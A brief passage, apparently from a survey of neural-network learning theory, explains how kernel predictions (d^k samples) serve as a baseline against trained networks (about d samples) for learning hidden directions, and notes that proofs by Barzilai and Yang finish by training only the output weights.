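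That comparison is possible only because the kernel prediction is exact enough to serve as a baseline. The same holds for the theorems on hidden directions, where the d^k examples a kernel needs are the baseline for the about d examples a trained network needs. Several of these proofs also use kernel methods in their final step. Once the hidden layer has its new features, both Barzilai and Yang train only the output weights, so the remaining problem is linear in the weights and the usual tools apply.
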